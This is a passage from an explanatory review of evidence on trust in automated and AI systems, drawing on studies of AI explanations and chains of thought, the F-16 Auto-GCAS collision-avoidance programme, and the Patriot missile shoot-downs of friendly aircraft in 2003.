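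However, the interviews are a weak test of Razin and Alexander's claim. All but two of the interviewees had worked in more than one role, so an "end user" might have been speaking as a developer. They discussed different systems, and nobody checked whether the information they asked for would have improved their decisions. They also all had postgraduate degrees, so their wishes may not be a good guide to what an infantry soldier or a taxi passenger needs.

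### When explanations help people catch errors

The programme's user studies, which involved about 12,700 people, only partly supported the chain. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. Interpreting the explanations also took effort, which could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong.

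An early experiment by Anderson and colleagues tested whether explanations improve people's mental models. People watched software play a strategy game, predicted its next moves and then described how they thought it worked. One group saw a map of what had influenced each decision, another saw bars showing the rewards the software expected from its options, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. Predictions were highly inconsistent in every group, so even the best explanation did not reliably give people a mental model they could use to predict the software's moves.

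In an experiment on trust and satisfaction, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*) asked 196 people to judge programs that recognise handwritten digits. About half saw only accuracy figures. The others also saw a coloured map of where each of two programs was uncertain, with examples of the digits. People who saw the maps gave the less uncertain program significantly better ratings, although both programs had the same accuracy figures. Yet they were no more satisfied with their explanation than people who saw only the figures. Measuring satisfaction alone would therefore have missed the maps' effect on the ratings.

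The result for trust is less impressive than it sounds because Newen and colleagues had told participants that a darker map meant a more certain program. People may have applied that rule without learning when either program was likely to fail.

Most people now encounter AI explanations as chains of thought, the step-by-step reasons that language models write out. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in such reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a moral situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning, which was either sound or had one planted flaw. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

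| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and invented details, and trust was lower when the reasoning contained them. Readers can check a contradiction against another step and an invented detail against the picture, but a missing step gives them nothing to check. The 39 percent figure for missing steps is probably too high, because 15.5 percent of people reported an error in sound reasoning. If the same share would have reported an error whatever they read, only about 28 percent of the remaining people noticed the missing step.

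People who missed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23), while those who reported a flaw gave it a trust rating of only 1.99. Park and colleagues also found that trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). They suggest that people judge reasoning by whether they like its conclusion. But spotting a flaw could also make people less inclined to accept the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that agreement makes people less attentive.

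Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error from 50 percent (with cautious wording) to 41 percent, but barely changed agreement or trust. Park and colleagues take this to mean that a confident tone makes people less critical. However, both averages seem to include responses to sound reasoning, because they are well below the 58 percent average for the three kinds of flaw. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer people reporting errors that weren't there.

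The experiment has two other limits. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error before giving their other answers, which probably made them more alert than someone reading a chatbot's answer at home. There was also no group that saw only the verdict, so the results can't show whether explanations made people more or less likely to accept wrong verdicts.

Two experiments from the previous section included such a comparison. In one, explanations helped people accept good advice about hotel reviews, but in the other, word-by-word shading of medical answers increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers.

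A second AI could check the reasoning, but AI also has trouble finding missing steps. The six models that Park and colleagues tested found 30 to 68 percent of them, compared with 70 to 94 percent of contradictions. In one test, telling the checker to look specifically for missing steps raised detection to 90 percent, but the checker then also reported errors in half of the sound explanations. An operator who received that many false alarms might soon ignore them.

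### Explanations for the wrong person or task

Supporters of explainable AI can reply that explanations fail when developers build them for the wrong person or task. The interviews give this some support. Most explainable systems give reasons for single decisions, often as heat maps or tables of numbers, but the interviewees more often wanted to know how a system works in general and where it fails. Some of Newen and colleagues' participants also asked for one explanation for experts and a simpler one for everyone else.

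The reply also fits the example of the unmanned vehicle. An engineer who already knew about the dead sensors could have used the short explanation safely, because the engineer only needed to learn why the vehicle took that road. The operator needed to hear about the sensors first.

Some developers already tailor explanations in this way. Hoffman and colleagues describe an IBM demonstration that explains the same loan decisions differently to a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. The demonstration shows that tailoring is possible, but not that it helps any of the three make better decisions. People can disagree about what to tell even a single group, as in the dispute over an F-16 cockpit warning display described in the next section.

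The reply is weak because it can be used to excuse any failure after the fact. To make it testable, researchers would have to say in advance whom an explanation is for, give it to that group and to others, and compare how well each group predicts the system's behaviour and decides when to overrule it. If the intended group did no better than the others, tailoring explanations to their audience would not solve the problem. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

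A developer who tailors an explanation by shortening it for a busy operator also risks leaving out something the operator needs, without either of them realising. Park and colleagues found that readers are worst at noticing omissions.

Hoffman and colleagues prefer to let people find things out for themselves. They suggest tutorials that include cases where the system struggles, and a way to contact its developers directly. An operator who could switch off a sensor in a simulator and watch the vehicle take the unwatched road would learn what the written explanation left out. But the operator might not think to try this, so a trainer who knows the edge cases may still need to suggest it.

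## The F-16 ground-collision system: pilots, testers, engineers and managers

Most of the experiments described so far gave one group of people a system to use for a short time. By contrast, researchers spent years studying trust in the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), and they questioned test pilots, engineers and ordinary squadron pilots. When a fighter jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls the jet up and hands control back to the pilot. It follows rules that engineers wrote and does not use machine learning. But several groups of people had to judge the same system, which is rare in AI research.

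Auto-GCAS prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented, overloaded or unconscious. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The page also describes a student pilot in Arizona who blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the jet upright and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull harder. Pilots fiercely resisted the system at first, according to the slides in *Distrust of Automation* (2021) from ASASI, a society of air-safety investigators.

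### How the system decides when to act

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, predicts its path and works out the profile of the ground ahead. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, so the pilot feels five times their normal weight. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

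Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that took over whenever the ground was near would spoil their missions. The Auto-GCAS team defined a false alarm by time instead of height, which earlier designers had used. In the team's flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had been at that moment, so the team could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

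From these tests, the team concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. For example, if a diving jet will hit the ground in 6 seconds and must begin a full pull-up within 4 seconds to miss it, the system should take over in 2.5 seconds, when impact is still 3.5 seconds away. The 1.5 seconds also has to cover any errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction of how the jet will climb.

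The engineers concluded from the same figure that a warning would not be enough. Earlier work had shown that an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to reliably begin a proper recovery. A warning therefore has to come at least 2 seconds before the last moment when a recovery can still avoid the ground, which is earlier than the 1.5-second limit allows. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance alarms. Their conclusion assumes that an early warning annoys pilots as much as an early takeover does, but the tests recorded when pilots pulled up, not when a warning bothered them. The case for automatic recovery doesn't depend on that assumption, because a warning can't help an unconscious pilot.

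Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off if it gets in their way, and it can't prevent crashes when it is off.

### Test pilots and engineers

For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots before the system entered service. All had flown with the system, and half had worked with it for at least two and a half years. The pilots filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews of up to an hour. The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15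 of the system's engineers and interviewed 12 of them.

The pilots cared most that the system did not take over when they didn't need it. Lyons and colleagues, who report on the test-pilot part of the same research, call this the main driver of trust. The pilots also valued that the system was reliable and pulled up the way they would. In the interviews, pilots said that it never acted sooner than they would have.

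The engineers said they believed what the data supported, and that their first impression of the system had little effect on their final trust in it. They felt responsible for the lives of the test pilots and tried to make up for not flying by being especially careful with the data. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter squadrons, reports that the final tests included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were a fair sample of real conditions, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560. A separate claim, that the system could have prevented up to 98 percent of past ground collisions, also depends on how many of those collisions it was designed to handle.

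Both studies asked people to mark their original and current positions on a graph of trust against the system's capability. A diagonal line showed where the two were equal, so marks above it meant overtrust and marks below it meant undertrust. The 11 test pilots who completed the graph tended to start below the line and end only slightly below it. The engineers' marks followed a similar pattern. Both groups said a healthy scepticism was part of their job.

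Each person supplied both numbers on the graph, so it shows whether people's trust is calibrated to their own opinion of the system, not whether that opinion is right. Koltai and colleagues describe the capability axis as showing what pilots perceived. A pilot who thought the system could prevent only 60 percent of crashes, and trusted it to that degree, would be exactly on the line even if the true figure was 98 percent. People also had to remember what they had thought at first, in some cases many years earlier.

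One engineer, asked to guess where pilots would place themselves on the graph, drew separate points for their trust that the system would save the aircraft and their trust that it would not interfere with the mission. Separate points are better because a pilot can have more trust in one than in the other.

The researchers also asked how much automation people would accept, on a scale from 1 to 10. Eighty percent of the engineers and 65 percent of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Level 7 was also the engineers' most common guess of what the pilots would choose, but only 46 percent of them guessed it. Niedober and colleagues nevertheless say that the engineers predicted the pilots' preference accurately.

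Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped develop and test the system may have been biased in its favour. The researchers were not complete outsiders either, since Mark Skoog of NASA, a co-author of both papers, had already written about the system's digital maps and testing. Contacts inside the Air Force and NASA also helped recruit the pilots. These ties gave the team access to bases and briefings, but may have made participants less willing to criticise the system. Participants' doubts therefore deserve more weight than their praise.

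### Reputation, rumour and money

Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and they said the team's reputation had raised their trust in the system before they flew it. But they also said they would be more likely to trust a new technology if it were presented by a fellow pilot rather than an engineer or manager. Pilots may respect engineers' competence and still think that only another pilot can tell them what it is like when the aircraft takes over.

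Rumours also affected trust. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip, prompted by the crash of an aircraft without Auto-GCAS, that the system did not work. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with a different system. The researchers blame similar names, the military's heavy use of acronyms, the system's long history and perhaps its opponents. Such confusion is a problem for any trust questionnaire, because some people may be rating the wrong system.

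Several pilots said that Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it. A pilot with this view could trust the system completely and still switch it off.

Some decision-makers apparently had a similar attitude. Test pilots told the researchers that combat systems often get money before safety systems do, and that some people who influenced funding still believed good pilots don't crash. The programme's supporters therefore presented Auto-GCAS as an improvement in combat as well as safety.

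But the programme's history suggests that a safety case can also work. Development began in 1984, and by 1996 the Air Force had run out of money for it, so the team sought foreign partners and Sweden joined. Niedober and colleagues identify a major turning point in 2003, when the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. An analysis in 2005 and 2006 found that ground-warning systems had not reduced the rate of these crashes, and that fighter aircraft could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. A defence safety council then provided $2.5 million to start the programme that prepared the system for service. According to Air Combat Command, the analyst behind the business case calculated that each dollar spent would save $65 worth of aircraft.

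The US Navy also argued for the system on safety grounds. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) quotes a budget request that calls the system a "significant safety improvement" and says it could have prevented several fatal crashes. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will now begin installing it.

Funders may therefore have responded more to an official target and a price than to the word "combat". Nobody tested this by giving similar funders different arguments. The evidence about funders is also indirect. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that the research team also questioned managers, but the two case-study papers cover only pilots and engineers.

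| Group | What they wanted or responded to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots | No unwanted takeovers, experience of flying with the system, and the word of fellow pilots | Questionnaires and interviews with 15 pilots |
| Engineers | Test data showing that it works as designed | Survey of 15 engineers and interviews with 12 |
| Funders | A combat case, according to pilots; an accident target and estimated savings, according to the programme's history | Accounts by other people |
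| Squadron pilots | Reliable performance, including lives saved | Interviews in the first year of a field study |

The table makes the groups look more different than they were. Pilots and engineers both began with doubts and wanted to see the system work before they trusted it. The pilots could see it work in flight, while the engineers relied on data from those flights.

### The dispute over the chevrons

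Auto-GCAS can show the pilot two arrowheads called chevrons on the transparent display at the front of the cockpit. They appear on the left and right when the system detects a possible collision, then move inward and meet when the automatic pull-up begins. The test pilots argued about whether squadron aircraft should show the chevrons by default. Koltai and colleagues report that developmental test pilots typically wanted them off and operational test pilots typically wanted them on.

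Pilots who favoured the chevrons said they make the system easier to anticipate. A pilot who sees them closing knows that the jet is about to take over, and can pull up first and stay in control. Lyons and colleagues also found that being able to anticipate the system helped test pilots trust it.

Pilots who opposed the chevrons feared that they would encourage risky flying. The gap between the chevrons shows how close the jet is to an automatic pull-up, so a pilot could use it to fly nearer to the ground than they would otherwise dare. The design of Auto-GCAS assumes that pilots will fly as they did before they had it.

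Keeping the benefit without the risk would be difficult. If a pilot needs 2 seconds to react, and the system takes control 1.5 seconds before the last moment, the chevrons must appear at least 3.5 seconds before the last moment for the pilot to act first. In the team's tests, pilots were still comfortable at that point. Chevrons that appear early enough to be useful will therefore also appear during low flying that pilots consider normal, when a bold pilot could use them as a gauge.

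Koltai and colleagues suggest that squadron pilots may not need the chevrons if test pilots have already used them to calibrate their own trust. This is doubtful, because a squadron pilot who has never felt an automatic pull-up doesn't gain that experience from someone else's test flights. A test pilot could describe it, and pilots do listen to one another, but a description doesn't show them what the system is about to do, as the chevrons would.

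The researchers also suggest that different groups of pilots may need different kinds of transparency, as Razin and Alexander claim for stakeholders in general. The dispute supports this less than it seems to, because both kinds of test pilot were discussing what squadron pilots should see, not what they needed themselves. Koltai and colleagues also don't say how many pilots took each side, and with only 15 participants, the split could reflect the views of a few people.

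Koltai and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle part of the argument. They would give the chevrons to some pilots in a simulator but not others, and check whether either group changes how low it flies.

### Whether pilots take more risks

Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto-GCAS would change the way they fly. One reported that it made flying lower more comfortable. Koltai and colleagues worry that pilots who believe the system will always save them could fly too aggressively and use it as a combat tool. They think pilots' professional culture makes this more likely because it encourages pilots to use every advantage they have.

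Three people are too few to show how common such changes would be in a squadron, and people who say their flying would change would not necessarily fly more dangerously. Low flying can also be useful in war. The programme had promoted Auto-GCAS partly as an improvement in combat, so it was predictable that pilots might use it to fight better. Whether flying lower is misuse depends on whether the mission requires it and whether the system can still recover the jet.

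Riskier flying would reduce the benefit but probably not cancel it. Suppose that 100 dangerous dives would all end in crashes without the system, and that the system prevents 98 percent of them, leaving two. If bolder flying doubled the number of dangerous dives, there would be four crashes. At that success rate, the number of dives would have to rise fiftyfold to cause 100 crashes. The bigger worry is that the 98 percent figure comes from accidents among pilots who flew without the system. If new habits led to dives that the system handles less well, and it prevented only 90 percent of 200 crashes, 20 would remain.

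### Squadron pilots

The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to its F-16 fleet in September 2014. Researchers could then study pilots who had not helped develop it, which avoids one source of bias.

In an online survey of 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots, only about 12 percent said the system had ever taken over their aircraft. The rest must have relied on training, reputation and other pilots' stories to judge it. Pilots' trust was related to their personal characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation they were in, but a single survey can't show which of these caused trust. A pilot may trust the system because of a good report about it, or remember good reports because they already trust it.

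The Air Force also planned a four-year field study, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year, when the researchers interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions of the system had developed, how well they understood it and whether it had changed their behaviour. Pilots generally liked the system. Like the test pilots, they described a healthy scepticism, and their trust grew as the system performed reliably and saved lives.

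Ho and colleagues conclude that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. They base this judgment on interviews, and it would be stronger with evidence that pilots could predict when the system would and wouldn't save them. Pilots also blamed the system's faults on hardware, which may help explain why the faults did not destroy their trust. They may have been right about the cause, but a sensor failure is just as dangerous as a software failure to a pilot heading for the ground.

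Two findings surprised the researchers. First, pilots reported that activations did not harm reputation. Some people believed that good pilots don't crash, so if this finding covers the reputation of the pilot whom the system saved, it removes one reason to switch the system off. Second, a cockpit cue that warns of an activation could change how pilots fly. This supports the developmental test pilots' concern about the chevrons, but it doesn't show how many pilots would fly differently or whether they would take more risks.

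Squadron pilots' trust would be hard to judge from whether they leave the system on. According to a news story from Edwards AFB, the California base where the Air Force tested Auto-GCAS, pilots have a checklist item to make sure it is on. A pilot who distrusts it may leave it on just to follow the checklist.

### What the number of saved pilots shows

The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, by the latest count. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Lockheed Martin's head in Israel gave these figures at a conference, and that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s. The number of pilots is higher, presumably because one of the jets had two seats.

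The count leaves out other aircraft. According to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022), the system activated in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. All three pilots landed safely. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin considers only one definite. They disagree because calling an incident a save means claiming that the aircraft would have crashed without the system, and a conscious pilot might have pulled up in time.

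The count is mainly useful to funders, who need to know whether the system saves enough lives and aircraft to justify its cost. It also helps squadron pilots, who told Ho and colleagues that lives saved affected their trust. But it doesn't include crashes that the system failed to prevent, so testers can't use it to work out how often the system works. It also doesn't address the test pilots' main concern. They would need to know how often Auto-GCAS has taken over from a pilot who was about to pull up anyway.

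## The Patriot missile system: what crews and commanders relied on

The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A needless launch can kill a pilot, whereas a needless takeover by Auto-GCAS takes control away from the pilot for a few seconds. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

British and American inquiries published summaries of what happened. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of why crews relied on the system. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's efforts to improve crews' vigilance after the shoot-downs. He had also warned the Army about the system's automatic mode in 1992, so he was partly defending his own prediction.

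### How the system decides what to shoot

A Patriot's radar follows each object in the sky as a track, and its computer sorts the tracks into aircraft and various kinds of missile. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British inquiry, the computer uses an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object answers a coded radio signal. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that replies automatically, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft whose equipment has broken gives no reply, and neither does a missile.

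In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode, so the main difference is that when they are slow or confused, the battery holds its fire in semi-automatic mode but shoots in automatic mode.

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where radar tracks are more crowded and ambiguous. Early studies found that its firing rules did not handle unusual cases reliably enough for use against aircraft. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

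This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an interception. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that in the first week, stray signals from friendly radars and jammers made Patriot computers detect missiles that did not exist. Batteries recorded 20 false targets and fired 22 or 24 missiles at them before engineers fixed the problem. Soldiers had no part in these decisions until their units changed to manual firing. One false alarm entered the record as a success when a battery got credit for intercepting a Scud near Dhahran on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack on the area.

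The best-known Patriot failure of that war was of the opposite kind. On 25 February 1991, a timing error that had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running made a battery at Dhahran look for a Scud in the wrong place. The battery never fired, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. The system had raised no alarm, so a crew more sceptical of alarms could not have prevented this.

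Hawley says the Army came out of the war too confident in the automatic mode. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The identification friend or foe (IFF) signal got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

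The Ministry of Defence found that several failures had combined:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew.
- The battery did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using.
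- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it. But the crew had followed procedures, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, also reached that conclusion.

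The missing IFF reply gave the crew little independent evidence that the computer was right, because it was also one of the computer's criteria. Even so, it must have seemed to confirm the danger.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each launch.

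On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre designated the object as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was being targeted. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The second battery fired two missiles, which destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

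Accounts differ on whether the command centre meant to fire. Hawley says that the tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" and wanted only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The Washington Post says the centre ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits either version. But the same summary says that staff had to launch quickly, which suggests that they intended to. If Hawley is right, the director was wrong about what the controls would do, and better displays or training might have helped, whereas if the official version is right, the director needed better evidence about the track.

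The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the batteries mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference created a track where there was nothing, and that the Patriot missile's own seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by the physicist Postol, offers an unofficial hypothesis that two similar radars following the same aircraft could together produce a false track, or "ghost" missile.

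An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight, and Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force then barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This rule would have made the Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, but Iraq fired no more of them.

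### Why a perfect record against missiles was not enough

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Batteries fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight definite successes and one probable success, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims nine successes. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, batteries did not fire at another six missiles because of where they were going to land.

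But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same month, so friendly flights outnumbered those nine missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. To see why this ratio matters, suppose that 10 enemy missiles arrive and the system detects all of them. Friendly aircraft pass the battery 10,000 times, and the system mistakes 0.1 percent of those passes for missiles.

| Hypothetical case | Alarm | No alarm |
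|---|---|---|
| 10 enemy missiles | 10 | 0 |
| 10,000 friendly passes | 10 | 9,990 |

The system catches every missile and is right about 99.9 percent of friendly passes, yet half of its alarms are false. The detection rate is the chance of an alarm if a missile is coming, but a crew needs to know the chance that a missile is coming if there is an alarm. That chance depends on the base rate, which is how common missiles are among the objects the radar detects. With 1,000 missiles instead of 10, about 99 percent of the alarms would be real. The same software could therefore deserve a crew's trust in a heavy missile attack but not when most of the traffic is friendly jets. The Defense Science Board similarly said that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy attacks and was a poor match for Iraq.

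Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* quotes a defence of the Patriot that overlooks this. Green, who had led a Patriot task force in Israel, noted that coalition aircraft had made more than 15,800 flights by mid-April. Even if Patriots had shot down two of them, he said, that would be "in the realm of 99.8 percent success". (The correct figure is 99.99 percent.) Either figure might reassure a pilot about the risk of a single flight, but it is little help to a commander deciding whether to believe an alarm. Of the 11 targets that Patriots shot down, nine were missiles and two, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft.

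Alarms in general may have been less accurate than that. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a reporter who lived with a Patriot battery during the war, as saying that crews saw missiles that did not exist and American aircraft labelled as missiles. Crews evidently did not fire at most of these, so they must have had some ability to spot false alarms. The published reports don't give the total number of false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate how often an alarm was real.

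Live tests would rarely reveal this weakness, because they can use only a few aircraft. If a system mistakes one friendly pass in 1,000 for a missile, a test with 100 passes has a 90 percent chance of showing no mistakes. Testers would need about 3,000 passes without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 percent. Even at 0.1 percent, half the alarms in the example would be false. Testers can simulate more aircraft, but this helps only if the simulations include problems such as broken IFF equipment and radar interference.

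Confirmation from a second battery is useful only if the two batteries make different mistakes. In the example, if their mistakes were unrelated, the second battery would confirm an average of 0.01 of the 10 false alarms, so a missile would almost certainly be coming when both batteries reported one. If the same interference caused false alarms at both batteries, the second might confirm eight of the 10. Then 10 of the 18 confirmed alarms would be real, or 56 percent, hardly better than the 50 percent for a single report. The people who fired on the F/A-18 grew more confident after the second report without knowing whether it was independent.

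A 50 percent chance of a real missile might still justify firing, since a missile could kill many soldiers. Waiting is easier to justify when a few more seconds would bring new evidence, as they probably would have for the Tornado.

### Three decisions, three kinds of evidence

The crew, their commanders and the Army each faced a different decision.

| Who decided | Decision | Evidence available | Evidence needed |
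|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | Whether to question one track | A symbol, a missing IFF reply and about a minute | Known friendly flights nearby, and practice at recognising false alarms |
| Commander | Which mode and rules to use | A good record against missiles and a general belief that the system was reliable | How often alarms are false in heavy friendly traffic, and what each order makes the launchers do |
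| Army | Whether to field the system, and with what training | Success against Scuds, but also close calls, poor IFF results and Hawley's warning | Tests with ordinary crews, many friendly aircraft and unexpected events |

The Army had less excuse than the crews, because training exercises had already shown that IFF performed poorly and operational tests had produced some of the same kinds of incident as the war. An investigator who read Hawley's 1992 paper after the war said it had predicted everything that happened. But Hawley admits that specialists like him are much better at predicting what kinds of error people will make than how many they will make or when. His warning therefore gave commanders no error rate to weigh against the danger from missiles.

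Ding (2024), who compares the Patriot shoot-downs with three other cases involving military software, gives more weight to how the Army bought the system. Ding attributes the malfunction to a gap between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. Hawley also criticises the development process, because it left most evaluation until it was too late to change the design. The standby arrangement is a good example of the gap between soldiers and contractors, because commanders wanted to pause before firing and the system gave them no clear way to do so in automatic mode.

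In *Trusted Partners*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) treat the F/A-18 shoot-down as a case of overtrust. They blame a combination of young, junior operators, a culture that encouraged trust in technology, training that reinforced it, and fear of a chemical attack. Junior rank may be the least important of these. The same study describes a simulator experiment in which all 25 pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though their other instruments looked normal. The more experienced pilots were less likely to notice when the automation failed.

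There is good evidence that crews relied on the Patriot too much, but less evidence that they trusted it too much, because nobody measured their trust. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have had doubts and fired anyway, since the rules allowed it, time was short and they believed their own lives were in danger. It is easier to show that the Army as an institution trusted the system too much. According to Hawley, its position before the war was that crews should trust the system without question.

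The Army later gave battalion headquarters better communications, improved the software that classifies tracks, and added false alarms like those of 2003 to its training. Hawley, writing in 2017, welcomed the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. Crews still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script.

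### What commanders need

*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, examines what commanders need before they can use AI in their decisions. It draws on interviews with experts and users in defence, universities and industry. Neither this study nor the one by Konaev and colleagues is a survey of commanders, so both mostly give analysts' views.

Balis and O'Neill argue that people must trust an AI's purpose, its data, how it processes them, its outputs, and the organisation around it. They describe these five kinds of trust as multiplicative, so if one is zero, overall trust is zero. They do not propose a way to measure the five, so the multiplication is only a figure of speech, but it is a better guide than an average. In the Patriot's case, good software could not make up for a missing IFF reply that the computer and crew both took as a sign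 of a missile.

Commanders can't check most of this themselves, so they often rely on people they know, which Balis and O'Neill call transitive trust. When the French Army began to pack parachutes by machine, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. The Army restored their confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. This convinced the soldiers because the supervisor shared their risk and could not choose a good parachute. But a few safe jumps are unlikely to reveal a fault that affects one parachute in 10,000. Balis and O'Neill warn that transitive trust will weaken as AI spreads to people who have never met its designers.

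They want organisations to train commanders to understand an AI system well enough to challenge it. More information may not be enough, because some commanders ask for new intelligence when the first report contradicts what they already believe.

Balis and O'Neill leave legal questions aside, but other sources suggest two legal grounds for trust. One is that a person keeps control of the weapon. Hawley says the US requirement for "positive human control" has never had a clear definition and in practice can mean little more than having someone at the console. The other is that someone can find out afterwards what happened and who was responsible. According to Konaev and colleagues, the Defense Department's principles make people responsible for what AI systems do and require the systems' data and design to be traceable. A commander who answers for an attack would also need a record of what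 the system displayed and who approved the attack.

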